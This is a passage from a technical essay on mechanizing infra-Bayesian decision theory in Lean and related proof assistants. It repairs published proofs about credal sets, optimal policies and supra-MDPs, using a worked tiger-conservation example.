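That inference is invalid when $E$ is infinite. A counterexample is a sequence of hypothetical environments $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ in which $\mu_k$ gives seeds in round 1 with certainty under $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ and never under the later policies or under $\pi$. For each $k$, the probability that $\mu_k$ gives seeds under $\pi_n$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Yet for every $n$, the environments $\mu_n, \mu_{n+1}, \dots$ give seeds with certainty under $\pi_n$, so the credal sets do not approach the limiting one, in which seeds never come. Real environments can't behave like this, because two policies that agree in round 1 have the same chance of seeds there. But the proof has to use that fact, which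 does not follow from convergence for each environment separately.

The bound $\beta^T$ does contain it, since it does not depend on $\mu$. To finish the proof, take any finite mixture $m = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i^{\pi}$ and form $m' = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i^{\pi'}$ from the same weights and environments. For every 1-Lipschitz $g$,

$$|m(g) - m'(g)| \le \sum_i \alpha_i\,|\mu_i^{\pi}(g) - \mu_i^{\pi'}(g)| \le \beta^T,$$

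so $m$ is within $\beta^T$ of a member of $\Lambda(\pi')$. The distance from $m$ to the set $\Lambda(\pi')$ is a continuous function of $m$, so the bound extends to limits of mixtures and hence to all of $\Lambda(\pi)$. Exchanging the two policies gives

$$d_H(\Lambda(\pi),\Lambda(\pi')) \le \beta^T.$$

This is stronger than Proposition 1, because the bound is the same for every law.

### An optimal policy

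Proposition 2 states that the worst-case expected loss is a continuous function of the policy, even when the loss function $g(\pi)$ itself varies continuously with the policy. The proof handles the change in the policy and the change in the loss function one at a time.

Lemma 5 changes the loss from $g(\pi_n)$ to $g(\pi)$ and keeps the credal set fixed. If two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, their maxima over the same set also differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The published argument uses the uniform continuity of $g$, but continuity at $\pi$ is enough.

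Next, the loss stays fixed and the credal set changes. A worst-case distribution for $\pi$ is the limit of distributions in the sets $\Lambda(\pi_n)$, so in the limit the worst-case loss for $\pi_n$ is at least that for $\pi$. It is also at most that for $\pi$, because worst-case distributions for the $\pi_n$ have a subsequence that converges to a member of $\Lambda(\pi)$.

Corollary 1 is about an agent with a prior $\zeta$ over laws, which minimizes its average worst-case loss. The set of policies is a product of copies of the finite set $A$, one for each finite history, so it is compact. A continuous function on it therefore attains its minimum on a closed set of policies. The rest of the proof appears in the sequence only as "a standard continuity argument". It still has to be shown that the average over $\zeta$ is continuous, and the repaired bound also helps with this. For a fixed continuous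 loss, changing the policy only after round $T$ changes the worst-case loss by at most the amount the loss can vary once $T$ rounds are fixed. This holds for every law, so it also holds for their average.

The argument needs finitely many actions, but a construction proposed in the sequence breaks this assumption. It uses probability distributions over the old actions as the new actions, so that deterministic policies can imitate randomized ones. The bird would then choose a number $p$, its probability of pulling lever 1. But an environment may react to $p$ in any way. Suppose the bird gets nothing with probability $p$ if $p > 0$ and with certainty if $p = 0$. Smaller values of $p$ are always better, except for 0 itself, so no policy is optimal. Infinite action sets therefore require the extra assumption that environments respond continuously to actions.

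### Which slips Lean would catch

The published proofs also contain smaller slips. As with the two in Gelb's introduction, the type checker would catch only some of them.

| Result | Slip | When it surfaces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemma 1 | compares a distance with a number of rounds | proof attempt |
| Lemma 2 | applies policies to infinite histories | type checking |
| Lemma 2 | uses an action where a set of actions is needed | type checking |
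| Lemma 4 | does not assume the credal set is nonempty | proof attempt |
| Lemma 5 | uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance between policies | type checking |
| Proposition 1 | uses equal probabilities of cylinders before establishing them | proof attempt |
| Proposition 1 | infers Hausdorff convergence from separate convergence | proof attempt |
| Corollary 1 | uses a prior that the statement never introduces | type checking |

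The proof of Lemma 1 mistakenly claims that $h'$ is in the ball of radius $\delta$ around $h$ exactly when $d(h,h') \ge N(\delta)+1$, where $N(\delta)$ is the largest $n$ with $\beta^n \ge \delta$. The left side of the inequality should be $t(h,h')$. Lean wouldn't report a type error, because it would silently convert the natural number $N(\delta)+1$ to a real number. Someone would notice the mistake only when trying to prove the claim, since $d$ is never more than 1.

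Lemma 2 states that each policy has a countable family of neighborhoods that shrink to it, so sequences are enough for checking continuity. The proof mistakenly indexes the product of copies of $A$ by infinite histories. Policies take finite histories, so applying one to an infinite history would be a type error in Lean. The error matters because there are uncountably many infinite histories, and the lemma is false for a product of that many copies of a set with two or more elements. With `List (A × O)` as the index type, Mathlib's general results on countable products prove the lemma automatically.

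Lemma 5 measures the distance between policies with a metric for probability measures, but a deterministic policy is not a probability measure. The proof requires convergence in the product topology.

The first slip in Proposition 1 is that the published estimate relies on the two measures giving each cylinder $D$ the same probability, but notes this only afterwards. The estimate replaces $g$ on $D$ by its largest value under one measure and its smallest value under the other, which can fail if the probabilities differ. For example, suppose $g$ ranges from 0.8 to 1 on $D$, which has probability 0.4 under the first measure and 0.5 under the second. The claimed bound is $|1 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.5| = 0$, but the integrals over $D$ could be 0.32 and 0.5.

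Readers also found a problem in the definition of policies. The sequence defines a deterministic policy as a partial function on only the histories that the policy itself allows, and describes the set of these as a subset of the product. A commenter objected that total functions which agree on the reachable histories should count as one policy. The respondent agreed that this gives a quotient of the product. The `Policy` type above avoids the question by using total functions and accepting the duplicates, since they have the same $\mu^\pi$ in every environment.

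### What the libraries contain

Mathlib's type `ProbabilityMeasure X` carries the topology of weak convergence. In *define the topology of weak convergence of measures*, kkytola added this topology and a version for finite measures. With this topology, Lemma 3 is almost the definition.

The compactness of $\Delta X$ comes from Mathlib's *Prokhorov theorem*. Its proof shows that every ultrafilter (a generalized sequence that eventually stays inside or outside any given set) converges. It constructs the limit from its integrals using the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, which turns positive linear functionals on continuous functions into measures. The file also covers noncompact spaces, where a set of probability measures has compact closure if it is tight. Mathlib's *Tight sets of measures* defines a set of measures as tight if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ some compact set contains all but $\varepsilon$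 of the mass of every measure in the set. The space of destinies is compact, so it can itself serve as that compact set, and only the compact case is needed.

*The Lévy-Prokhorov Metric* (Hirata, 2024) formalizes the same material in Isabelle, including weak convergence, Prokhorov's theorem and a metric that induces the weak topology. When Hirata compared the two systems, Mathlib already had the topology and this metric, but the Isabelle development covered more.

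Mathlib also defines the Hausdorff distance, makes the nonempty compact subsets of a metric space into a metric space, and includes a lemma that taking closures does not change the Hausdorff distance between two sets. That lemma replaces the last step of the repair.

The Hausdorff distance on credal sets requires a metric on measures, and the Lévy–Prokhorov metric is available. In this metric, $m$ and $m'$ are within $\varepsilon$ if, for every measurable set $B$, $m(B)$ is at most $\varepsilon$ plus the $m'$-probability of the points within $\varepsilon$ of $B$, and the same holds with $m$ and $m'$ exchanged. The bound $\beta^T$ is even easier to prove here than in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, and the proof needs no integrals. For any $B$, the union of all $T$-round cylinders that meet $B$ contains $B$, has the same probability under $\mu^\pi$ and $\mu^{\pi'}$, and lies within $\beta^T$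 of $B$. Both metrics induce the same topology on credal sets, so Proposition 1 means the same with either.

Affeldt, Garrigue, Nowak and Saikawa have formalized a monad of convex sets of distributions in Rocq to model programs that make both random and unspecified choices. The monad chains steps, so that each outcome of the first step leads to a new convex set. Their distributions have finite support and their sets need not be closed. These definitions suit single steps and finite horizons, but they do not provide measures on infinite destinies or guarantee that a worst case is attained.

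### Sets or functionals

The direct encoding of a credal set in Lean follows the definition:

```lean
structure CredalSet (X : Type) where
  carrier  : Set (ProbabilityMeasure X)
  nonempty : carrier.Nonempty
  closed   : IsClosed carrier
  convex   : ∀ m ∈ carrier, ∀ m' ∈ carrier,
               ∀ p : unitInterval, mix p m m' ∈ carrier
```

This sketch omits the conditions on `X`. It needs the helper `mix`, which forms the mixture with weights $p$ and $1-p$, because Mathlib's general notion of convexity requires a type with addition, and the sum of two probability measures is not a probability measure.

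The alternative is to keep only the worst-case expectations. A credal set $\theta$ determines the functional

$$\phi(f) = \max_{m\in\theta} m(f)$$

on continuous functions. If the chance that a lever fails is between 0.1 and 0.7, a loss of 1 for failure has $\phi = 0.7$, and a loss of 1 for seeds has $\phi = 0.9$. Their sum is a loss of 1 in every case, for which $\phi$ is 1 rather than 1.6. In general, $\phi$ is monotone and *sublinear*, which means that $\phi(f+g) \le \phi(f)+\phi(g)$ and $\phi(cf) = c\,\phi(f)$ for $c \ge 0$. It also satisfies $\phi(f+c) = \phi(f)+c$ for constants $c$.

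No information is lost, because

$$\theta = \{m : m(f) \le \phi(f) \text{ for all continuous } f\}.$$

Every member of $\theta$ satisfies these inequalities. If $m_0$ is not in $\theta$, the Hahn–Banach theorem separates it from $\theta$ by some continuous $f$ with $m_0(f) > \phi(f)$, so $m_0$ violates one of them. Conversely, every functional with the listed properties comes from a credal set. Given $f_0$, Hahn–Banach provides a linear functional $\ell \le \phi$ with $\ell(f_0) = \phi(f_0)$. If $f \ge 0$, then $\ell(-f) \le \phi(-f) \le 0$, so $\ell$ is positive. The rule for constants gives $\ell(1) = 1$. By the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem, $\ell$ is then the expectation under some probability measure, and the expectation of $f_0$ under this measure is $\phi(f_0)$. Mathlib has both theorems, so formalizing the duality is realistic.

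For infra-regret, a mechanization can do without the duality at first. Mixtures and limits never exceed the largest value among the distributions they come from, so $\mathbb{E}_{\Lambda_E(\pi)}[L]$ equals the supremum of $\mu^\pi(L)$ over $\mu \in E$. One can take that as the definition:

```lean
noncomputable def worstCase (E : Set (Env A O))
    (L : (ℕ → A × O) → ℝ) (π : Policy A O) : ℝ :=
  ⨆ μ : E, ∫ h, L h ∂(law μ.1 π)

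theorem exists_optimal (E : Set (Env A O))
    (L : (ℕ → A × O) → ℝ) (hL : Continuous L) :
    ∃ π, ∀ π', worstCase E L π ≤ worstCase E L π' := by
  have hc : Continuous (worstCase E L) := sorry
  obtain ⟨π, _, hπ⟩ :=
    isCompact_univ.exists_isMinOn Set.univ_nonempty hc.continuousOn
  exact ⟨π, fun π' => hπ (Set.mem_univ π')⟩
```

The symbol `⨆` is the supremum, and `∫ h, L h ∂(law μ.1 π)` is the expected loss under $\mu^\pi$. The sketch, which nobody has compiled, again omits the conditions that `A` and `O` are finite with the discrete topology and that `A` is nonempty. Apart from the `sorry`, the proof applies the fact that a continuous function on a compact space attains its minimum.

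The `sorry` stands for the estimate from the repair, with $L$ in place of $g$. For discounted loss, if $\pi$ and $\pi'$ agree on histories of fewer than $T$ rounds, $\mu^\pi(L_\gamma)$ and $\mu^{\pi'}(L_\gamma)$ differ by at most $\gamma^T$ for every $\mu$, so their suprema over $E$ do too. This proof doesn't use Prokhorov's theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric or the Hausdorff distance. It would probably take a few hundred lines of Lean, most of them for the product formula. An empty `E` is still a trap, because Lean defines the supremum of an empty set of real numbers as 0, so the theorem holds but every policy is optimal with a loss of 0.

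The set encoding becomes useful when a theorem depends on which distributions belong to a law. For example, *Crisp Supra Decision Processes* calls an environment $\mu$ compatible with $\Lambda$ if $\mu^\pi \in \Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$. In dual form, the condition is $\mu^\pi(f) \le \mathbb{E}_{\Lambda(\pi)}[f]$ for every policy $\pi$ and every continuous $f$. It therefore seems easier to start with functionals and prove the duality later.

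### The general infradistributions of 2020

An example shows why Kosoy and Appel's original hypotheses contain more than a set of distributions. Using rewards, as the 2020 posts do, suppose a set contains two distributions, the first giving rain a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If it stays dry, the reward is 0.5 under either plan and either distribution. If it rains, plan P earns 0.4 under the first distribution and 1 under the second, while plan Q earns 0.6 under the first and 0.1 under the second.

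| | Plan P | Plan Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward, first distribution | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Expected reward, second distribution | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Worst case in advance | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Worst case after rain, each distribution updated separately | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The agent prefers Q in advance. If it conditions each distribution separately once it rains, it switches to P, because this update discards the low probability of rain under the second distribution and the reward the agent would have received there in the dry case.

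An infradistribution stores both facts. Its elements are pairs $(m,b)$ of a measure $m$, whose total mass need not be 1, and a number $b \ge 0$. The value of a reward function $f$ is the smallest $m(f)+b$ over these pairs. After rain, the first distribution becomes a measure of mass 0.9 with $b = 0.05$, and the second becomes a measure of mass 0.1 with $b = 0.45$. The values of P and Q are then 0.41 and 0.46, as before, so the agent keeps to its plan. The actual update also rescales these values without changing their order. Credal sets are the case where every mass is 1 and every $b$ is 0. Supracontributions, which *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses for problems with predictors, are between credal sets and infradistributions in generality.

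An infradistribution can be described as a set of pairs or as a functional on functions with values in $[0,1]$. The set has to satisfy seven conditions, including one that requires it to contain every pair whose addition would not change any value and two on its minimal pairs. The functional only has to be concave, monotone, uniformly continuous and normalized. Proposition 42 in *LBIT Proofs 6 Propositions 39 47* shows that the distance between two functionals and the Hausdorff distance between the corresponding sets are each at most a constant times the other.

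This also favors functionals. After a change of sign from rewards to losses, the functional of a credal set satisfies all four conditions and a few more, so a library built on functionals could cover the general theory by dropping assumptions, while one built on sets of probability measures would have to replace its basic type. The newer sequence uses credal sets throughout its results on decision processes and learnability, so a first mechanization can leave out the pairs.

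## Markov decision processes with sets of transition probabilities

An environment can respond differently to every history, so a hypothesis made of arbitrary environments is usually too large to compute with. Most reinforcement learning assumes the agent can see a *state*, which contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) has a finite set $S$ of states, a starting state $s_0$, a finite set $A$ of actions, a loss $L(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability distribution $T(s,a)$ over the next state. The infra-Bayesian version replaces each distribution $T(s,a)$ with a credal set.

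Planning means finding a good policy when $T$ is known, and learning means acting well when $T$ is unknown. For ordinary MDPs, formalizations in proof assistants cover planning thoroughly but learning only a little.

### Planning in a known process

Planning proofs rely on the *Bellman operator*. It takes a guess $V(s)$ at the future loss from each state and revises it by looking one round ahead:

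$$(\mathcal{B}V)(s) = \min_{a}\Big[L(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a)(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Totals in this section leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, which does not affect how policies compare. If two guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, the revised guesses differ by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so $\mathcal{B}$ is a *contraction*. It therefore has exactly one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, and repeated revision converges to it from any starting guess. It remains to prove that this fixed point is the least expected loss that any policy achieves.

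In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) prove this in Isabelle, with rewards in place of losses. Their optimum ranges over all policies, including randomized and history-dependent ones. They also prove that a finite MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary (dependent only on the current state). They define the value of a policy as its expected reward over infinite sequences, which they get from Hölzl's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem. Two earlier formalizations avoided infinite sequences by adding up the expected reward at each time step, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz prove that the two definitions agree. *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2025) provides the optimality equations as an AFP entry that Isabelle users can import.

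The earlier formalizations prove somewhat less. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (Chevallier and Fleuriot, 2021) compares only stationary policies. For $\gamma < 1$, it shows that an optimal policy exists, that value iteration (applying $\mathcal{B}$ repeatedly) finds a policy within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in finite time, and that policy iteration finds an exactly optimal one. Policy iteration repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and switches to better actions where it can. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) proves in Rocq that both algorithms converge to the best stationary policy. It also allows non-stationary policies when the number of rounds is finite.

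The verified algorithms of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz are also executable and run on planning problems with millions of transitions. While verifying them, they found a mistake in a textbook's correctness proof for Gauss–Seidel value iteration, a variant that uses each updated value immediately. For processes too large to list state by state, *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) verifies an algorithm that approximates $V$ by a weighted sum of simple functions. If the weights converge, the error is at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change that one more application of the Bellman operator would make.

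In *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, Bøving and Matheja (2026) use Lean to formalize total costs without discounting. Costs may then be infinite and the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, so they use order theory. The operator is monotone on a complete lattice, so it has a least fixed point, which they prove is the optimal expected cost. The result holds when the decision-maker maximizes the cost. It also holds for minimization if each state has finitely many actions and successors. The Lean package *Basic Probability Formalization in Lean*, still at version 0.1.0 in December 2025, aims to show that dynamic programming can compute optimal stationary policies.

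### Learning from samples

None of these algorithms learns, because each receives $T$ as input. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) makes the same distinction and proves in Lean that two learning algorithms converge. The first, Q-learning, estimates for each state and action the reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After each round, it moves the estimate for the pair it just tried slightly toward the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest estimate at the next state. The estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. The second, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of a given policy as a weighted sum of state features.

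The usual proofs compare the algorithm with a differential equation, an approach that is not yet easy in Mathlib. Zhang instead uses the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, by which a nonnegative random sequence converges if its expected increases have a finite sum. Others had already formalized Dvoretzky's theorem in Rocq and Isabelle, and one of them thought a formal proof for Q-learning was close. Zhang disagrees because, with the step sizes now in common use, one must also show that the step sizes used at each state–action pair add up to infinity, which is hard to formalize without a probability space of infinite sequences. Zhang gets that space from Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem.

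A regret bound requires much more than convergence. In these theorems a fixed policy chooses the actions, so the agent never acts on what it has learned. The theorems also give no rate at which the estimates improve. The temporal-difference theorem further assumes that the process can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps.

With credal sets, estimates of a transition probability may not even converge. A probability that can be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.2 may alternate between these two values in ever longer runs, as in the earlier coin example. There are pen-and-paper proofs of regret bounds for unknown processes of this kind that restart after a fixed number of rounds.

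### Supra-MDPs and copolicies

The fourth part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* defines a *crisp supra-MDP* as an MDP in which every $T(s,a)$ is a credal set over $S$. Its example is a population of Sumatran tigers, which is either extant or extinct. Each year, a conservation group that knows the state either prevents poaching or does nothing. If the group prevents poaching, an extant population dies out with probability 0.06. If it does nothing, the probability of extinction depends on how well connected the subpopulations are, which is hard to measure and changes over time. This probability is 0.2 at 25 per cent connectivity and 0.08 at 50 per cent, so the credal set for doing nothing contains every extinction probability from 0.08 to 0.2. An extinct population stays extinct.

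A *copolicy* is a rule by which nature picks a distribution after each history $h$ and action $a$. It must satisfy $\sigma(h,a) \in T(s,a)$, where $s$ is the last state in $h$, or $s_0$ if $h$ is empty. When the agent's observations are the states themselves, a copolicy is an environment. The copolicies therefore generate a crisp causal law, and the earlier definitions apply to it. In Lean, this could look as follows (again uncompiled, and without the conditions that the sets are closed and convex):

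```lean
variable {S A : Type}

structure SupraMDP (S A : Type) where
  s0 : S
  T  : S → A → Set (PMF S)
  nonempty : ∀ s a, (T s a).Nonempty
  L  : S → A → ℝ

def lastState (M : SupraMDP S A) (h : List (A × S)) : S :=
  (h.getLast?.map Prod.snd).getD M.s0

def IsCopolicy (M : SupraMDP S A) (σ : Env A S) : Prop :=
  ∀ h a, σ h a ∈ M.T (lastState M h) a
```

Here `Env A S` is the earlier type of environments, with states as observations. The earlier function `worstCase`, applied to the set of all `σ` with `IsCopolicy M σ`, gives the worst-case loss of a policy, and `exists_optimal` already provides an optimal policy. However, both that policy and a copolicy may depend on the whole history. For example, a copolicy could set the extinction probability to 0.08 in the first ten years and 0.2 from then on.

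Sometimes the agent observes something other than the state but can work out the state from the history. For this case, the sequence requires that, for each distribution $\theta$ in $T(s,a)$, at most one state with positive probability under $\theta$ produces any given observation. Because $T(s,a)$ is convex, this condition also prevents two distributions in the set from leading to different states with the same observation, which the agent could not tell apart. An equal mixture of the two distributions would also belong to $T(s,a)$ and give both states positive probability, violating the condition. A formal proof would have to include this step, and a library that stored only the extreme points of each set would need a stronger condition.

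### Backward induction for the tigers

When the number of rounds is finite, one can compute an optimal policy by starting from the last round. Let $V_n(s)$ be the least worst-case loss from round $n$ to the final round $N$, starting in state $s$. Then $V_N(s) = \min_a L(s,a)$, and for $n < N$

$$V_n(s) = \min_{a}\Big[L(s,a) + \max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\,V_{n+1}(s')\Big].$$

With discounting, a factor $\gamma$ goes before the maximum.

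Suppose the plan covers three years, and each year's loss is 1 if the population is extinct, 0.2 if it is extant and managed, and 0 if it is extant and unmanaged.

| Year | Extinct | Extant, manage | Extant, do nothing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | do nothing |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | do nothing |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.2 = 0.508 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 | manage |

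Extinction always leads to the larger future loss, so the worst-case probability is 0.2 each time. The group should manage in the first year and then stop. A planner who used the midpoint, 0.14, would never manage, because the total loss would then be 0.400 for doing nothing in the first year and 0.452 for managing.

The recursion printed in the sequence omits $L(s,a)$, the loss of the current round:

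$$C_n(s) = \min_{a}\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\,C_{n+1}(s').$$

This formula gives the least worst-case loss of the final round alone. It leaves out the loss that management adds in years 1 and 2, so following it means managing in both years. The worst-case total loss is then 0.564, compared with 0.508 for the optimal policy and 0.56 for never managing.

Lean would accept the faulty recursion as a definition because all the types match. Someone could even prove that $C_n$ always lies between 0 and 1. The omission would show up only when someone tried to prove that the recursion gives the least worst-case total loss, because the induction step would require an equation with the current loss on only one side. The verified recursion of Schäffeler and Abdulaziz for ordinary MDPs includes the current reward, so adapting their proof would avoid the error.

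### Nature as a second player

The sequence also describes a supra-MDP as a zero-sum *stochastic game*, in which two players' actions determine how the state changes. The agent chooses $a$, nature sees this and chooses $\theta$ from $T(s,a)$, and the next state is drawn from $\theta$. The published definition gives $T$ the type $S \times A_1 \to A_2$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two players' action sets. This makes $T(s,a)$ a single action of nature, but the accompanying text describes a set of available actions. Lean would therefore reject the expression $\theta \in T(s,a)$. The values of $T$ should be subsets of $A_2$.

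The same passage contains a second mistake, which Lean would not catch. It says that nature selects the $\theta$ that maximizes the expected value of $\min_{a'}L(s',a')$, which is only the loss of the next round. Suppose nature can lead the agent to a state where the loss is 0.5 once and 0 afterwards, or to one where the loss is 0 at first and 1 in every later round. Under this formula, nature picks the first, although the second is far worse for the agent in a long game. Nature should maximize the expected total of all future losses, as in the correct recursion.

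The sequence classifies the game as *single-controller*, meaning that only one player influences the transitions. This classification works only because the agent's management of the tigers affects their chance of survival indirectly, by restricting nature's options. A theorem about single-controller games would not apply if it assumed that neither player can restrict the other's options.

Once the agent's stationary policy $\pi$ is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP. Nature's actions in state $s$ are the distributions in $T(s,\pi(s))$, and it tries to maximize the loss. Hölzl's Isabelle definition of a finite MDP already has this form. According to Chevallier and Fleuriot, he represents an action by the distribution it leads to, so a process maps each state to a finite set of distributions. In the tiger example, two distributions are enough, with extinction probabilities 0.08 and 0.2, because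 the expected loss is largest at one end of the interval. Hölzl's theorems concern which states a process reaches and when, but the later theorems about rewards also apply to nature's problem.

The existing libraries have no operator that alternates between a minimizing agent and a maximizing nature. Bøving and Matheja let the user choose between maximizing and minimizing, but that choice applies to every decision in the process.

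### Why a stationary policy is optimal

In a supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, some stationary policy minimizes the worst-case loss. Appel and Kosoy give a proof in *Proof section to crisp supra decision processes*. They start from any optimal policy and change it so that, from time $n$ on, it follows an optimal policy for the state at time $n$. They claim that this change never increases the worst-case loss. Making it at times 0, 1, 2 and so on produces a sequence of policies. In the limit, the agent always takes the first action of an optimal policy for its current state, so the limit is stationary.

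The claim depends on splitting the worst-case expectation at time $n$:

$$\max_{m\in\Lambda(\pi)} m(L_\gamma) = \max_{m_1}\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim m_1}\Big[\max_{m_2} m_2(L_\gamma)\Big].$$

On the right side, $m_1$ ranges over the possible distributions of the first $n$ rounds, and $m_2$ over the possible distributions of destinies that continue $h$. The proof section states this for every crisp causal law, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, suppose a law has two environments, and in both, lever 1 gives seeds in round 1 with probability 0.5. In the first environment, lever 1 fails in round 2 exactly if it gave seeds in round 1, and in the second, exactly if it did not. The bird always pulls lever 1, and only the loss in round 2 counts. The expected loss is 0.5 in both environments, so the left side is 0.5. The right side is 1, because after either result in round 1, the lever is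 certain to fail in one of the environments.

On the right side, nature can choose a continuation separately for each history, while under the law it must commit to one environment in advance. Splitting is valid when combining any allowed environment up to time $n$ with any choice of one allowed continuation after each history of length $n$ gives an environment that is also allowed. Operations researchers, who study these processes under the name *robust Markov decision processes*, call this kind of condition *rectangularity*.

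Supra-MDPs satisfy this condition because the definition of a copolicy constrains nature's choice at each history separately. Given a copolicy $\sigma$ for the first $n$ rounds and a copolicy $\sigma_h$ for the continuation of each history $h$ of length $n$, let nature follow $\sigma$ before time $n$ and the matching $\sigma_h$ afterwards. Every choice still lies in the required set, so the result is a copolicy. A mechanization should therefore state the splitting lemma for supra-MDPs rather than for all laws. The condition would fail, for example, if the tigers' connectivity were unknown but constant, because nature could not use 0.08 in one year and 0.2 in the next.

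Two smaller problems are easy to fix. The proposition lists an observation set and an observation map as parts of a supra-MDP, but the definition includes neither, so the statement would not pass the type checker. The proof also relies on "the claim above" for the optimality of the limiting policy, but that claim covers only the policies in the sequence. These policies converge to the limiting policy, so the earlier result that the worst-case loss is continuous in the policy fills the gap.

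### A proof by contraction

A mechanization could avoid the splitting lemma by working with the minimax version of the Bellman operator:

$$(\mathcal{M}V)(s) = \min_{a}\Big[L(s,a) + \gamma\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\theta(V)\Big],$$

where $\theta(V)$ is the expectation of $V$ under $\theta$. If $V$ and $W$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, so do $\theta(V)$ and $\theta(W)$ for each $\theta$, and therefore also their maxima over $T(s,a)$. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the difference to $\gamma\varepsilon$, and taking the minimum over actions does not increase it. So $\mathcal{M}$ is a contraction, and the versions of Banach's theorem in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq apply to it unchanged.

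The operator is also monotone, meaning a larger $V$ never gives a smaller result. We can therefore apply a rule that Vajjha and colleagues mechanized as *contraction coinduction*: if $F$ is a monotone contraction and $F(V) \le V$, then the fixed point of $F$ is at most $V$. This rule can be used to prove that enlarging the credal sets never lowers the optimal worst-case loss. If $V'$ is the fixed point for the larger sets, applying $\mathcal{M}$ with the smaller sets to $V'$ gives at most $V'$, so by the rule the fixed point for the smaller sets is at most $V'$.

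Arguments that depend on linearity do not carry over. Chevallier and Fleuriot compute the exact value of a stationary policy by inverting a matrix, as do Schäffeler and Abdulaziz. The maximum over $\theta$ makes the corresponding equation nonlinear, so policy iteration would need a new way to evaluate policies.

It remains to connect the fixed point $V^*$ of $\mathcal{M}$ with the losses of actual policies. Let $\pi^*$ be the stationary policy that takes a minimizing action in each state. Against any copolicy, the loss of a round plus $\gamma$ times the expected $V^*$ of the next state is at most $V^*$ of the current state. Over $n$ rounds this gives

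$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t L(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_n)] \le V^*(s_0).$$

As $n$ grows, the second term vanishes, so the worst-case loss of $\pi^*$ is at most $V^*(s_0)$. For the lower bound, let the agent use any policy and let nature always pick a $\theta$ that maximizes $\theta(V^*)$. The same calculation with the inequality reversed shows that the loss is at least $V^*(s_0)$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

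This proof needs the distribution over destinies for only one policy and one copolicy at a time, which the Ionescu-Tulcea library provides. Nature's choice in the second half depends only on the current state and action. With discounting and no final round, the optimal worst-case loss is therefore the same even if nature must fix all its distributions at the start, as with constant connectivity.

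### Merging states

Supra-MDPs can also simplify an ordinary MDP that has too many states. Let $c$ map each state to a merged state, and let $c_*$ turn a distribution over states into one over merged states by adding up probabilities. The transitions from a merged state $\tilde s$ are

$$\tilde T(\tilde s,a) = \overline{\mathrm{ch}}\,\{\,c_*T(s,a) : c(s)=\tilde s\,\}.$$

The tiger example can arise this way from an MDP with three states: extinct, extant with 25 per cent connectivity, and extant with 50 per cent connectivity. Merging the two extant states gives the interval from 0.08 to 0.2.

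If a policy sees only merged states, any upper bound on its worst-case loss in the merged process also bounds its expected loss in the original MDP. After a merged history, each original state within the current merged state has some conditional probability. Averaging the distributions $c_*T(s,a)$ with these weights gives the distribution of the next merged state. Since $\tilde T(\tilde s,a)$ is convex, it contains this average. The averages therefore define a copolicy, with an arbitrary permitted choice after histories of probability 0. This copolicy gives merged destinies the same distribution as the original MDP does, so the policy's expected loss in the original MDP is at most its worst-case loss in the merged process.

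The copolicy usually has to depend on the history. If the tigers' connectivity is constant and both levels are equally likely, the chance of extinction in a year without management is 0.14. If the tigers survive that year, 50 per cent connectivity becomes slightly more likely, and the chance of extinction in the next year without management falls to 0.136. A definition that let the copolicy depend only on the current merged state would exclude this behavior, and the proof would fail.

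The published construction specifies the merged transitions but not the merged loss. For the guarantee to hold, a merged state's loss under each action must be at least that of every original state it contains, so the natural choice is the maximum of those losses. In the tiger example, the two extant states have the same losses, so the merged state can use them unchanged.

If connectivity is in fact 50 per cent throughout, managing only in the first year gives an expected loss of 0.395 over three years, below the guaranteed maximum of 0.508. A planner who knew the connectivity would never manage and would expect to lose 0.234.

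## Partially observed processes and predictors of the agent's policy

A supra-MDP with only the states extinct and extant cannot represent the tigers' connectivity as unknown but constant. Adding hidden states solves this by making nature choose between 25 and 50 per cent connectivity at the start and keep to its choice, while the conservation group sees only whether any tigers are left.

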